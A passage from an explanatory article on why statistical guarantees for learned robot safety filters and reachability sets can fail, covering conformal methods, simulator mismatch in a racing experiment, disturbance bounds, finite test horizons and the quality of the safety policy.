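Like the share of unsafe decisions that Marchesini and colleagues measure, the guarantee doesn't account for how often the robot reaches each state. It still holds if the unsafe 0.1 percent of the trusted region is a doorway that the robot uses in every run. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) similarly notes that a region produced by a conformal method can contain a new sample with high probability and still differ greatly from the full set of states the system can reach.

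A safety filter makes this mismatch likely. It normally lets the task policy act and switches to the safety policy only near the edge of the trusted region, where a small error in the learned value matters most. Sampling one state from each of many ordinary runs with the filter on would test the states that matter in use. The guarantee would then apply to that distribution until either policy changed.

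*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the switching threshold during the run by comparing the learned value before and after each step. Its guarantee applies to the average rate of actions that are unsafe according to the learned value. If the learned value doesn't reflect a hazard at all, that rate can stay low even while the robot repeatedly hits the hazard.

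Test runs are also affected by the simulator's errors. In one racing experiment, Chen and colleagues computed a safety value from a simplified model of the car and let the matching safety controller take over when the value fell below 4.2 metres. A newly initialised racing policy completed almost 80 percent of a lap with this controller, compared with just over 5 percent without it. The share of the lap completed with the controller fell as the policy learned to drive faster. Braking hard and steering towards the centre is the best response in the simplified model, but it made the car spin in the more realistic simulator, a problem that test runs in the simplified model would not have revealed.

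Two of the 2026 methods allow for some of this error. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray subtract the largest distance a disturbance could push the robot off course. A run that stays 0.3 metres clear of an obstacle passes if the robot could drift by 0.2 metres, but fails if it could drift by 0.4. But the bound on the drift has to be correct. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) learns a model of the environment from data and uses conformal prediction to allow for the model's errors.

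The tests also cover only a limited time. A car that has not collided by the end of the simulated run may collide soon after, so passing does not prove that a state is feasible forever. Longer runs reduce this problem but take more computation.

Finally, the result depends on the safety policy, which has the same limits as any other reference policy. In the invented example, a better policy might have kept state 3 safe, in which case the correction discarded two recoverable states, 3 and 4. A half-trained safety policy can shrink the trusted region even where the network's values are right.

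The guarantee doesn't cover the task policy, which may cause a violation from a trusted state if the safety policy never takes over. An engineer can check whether such a violation was avoidable by running the safety policy from the same state.
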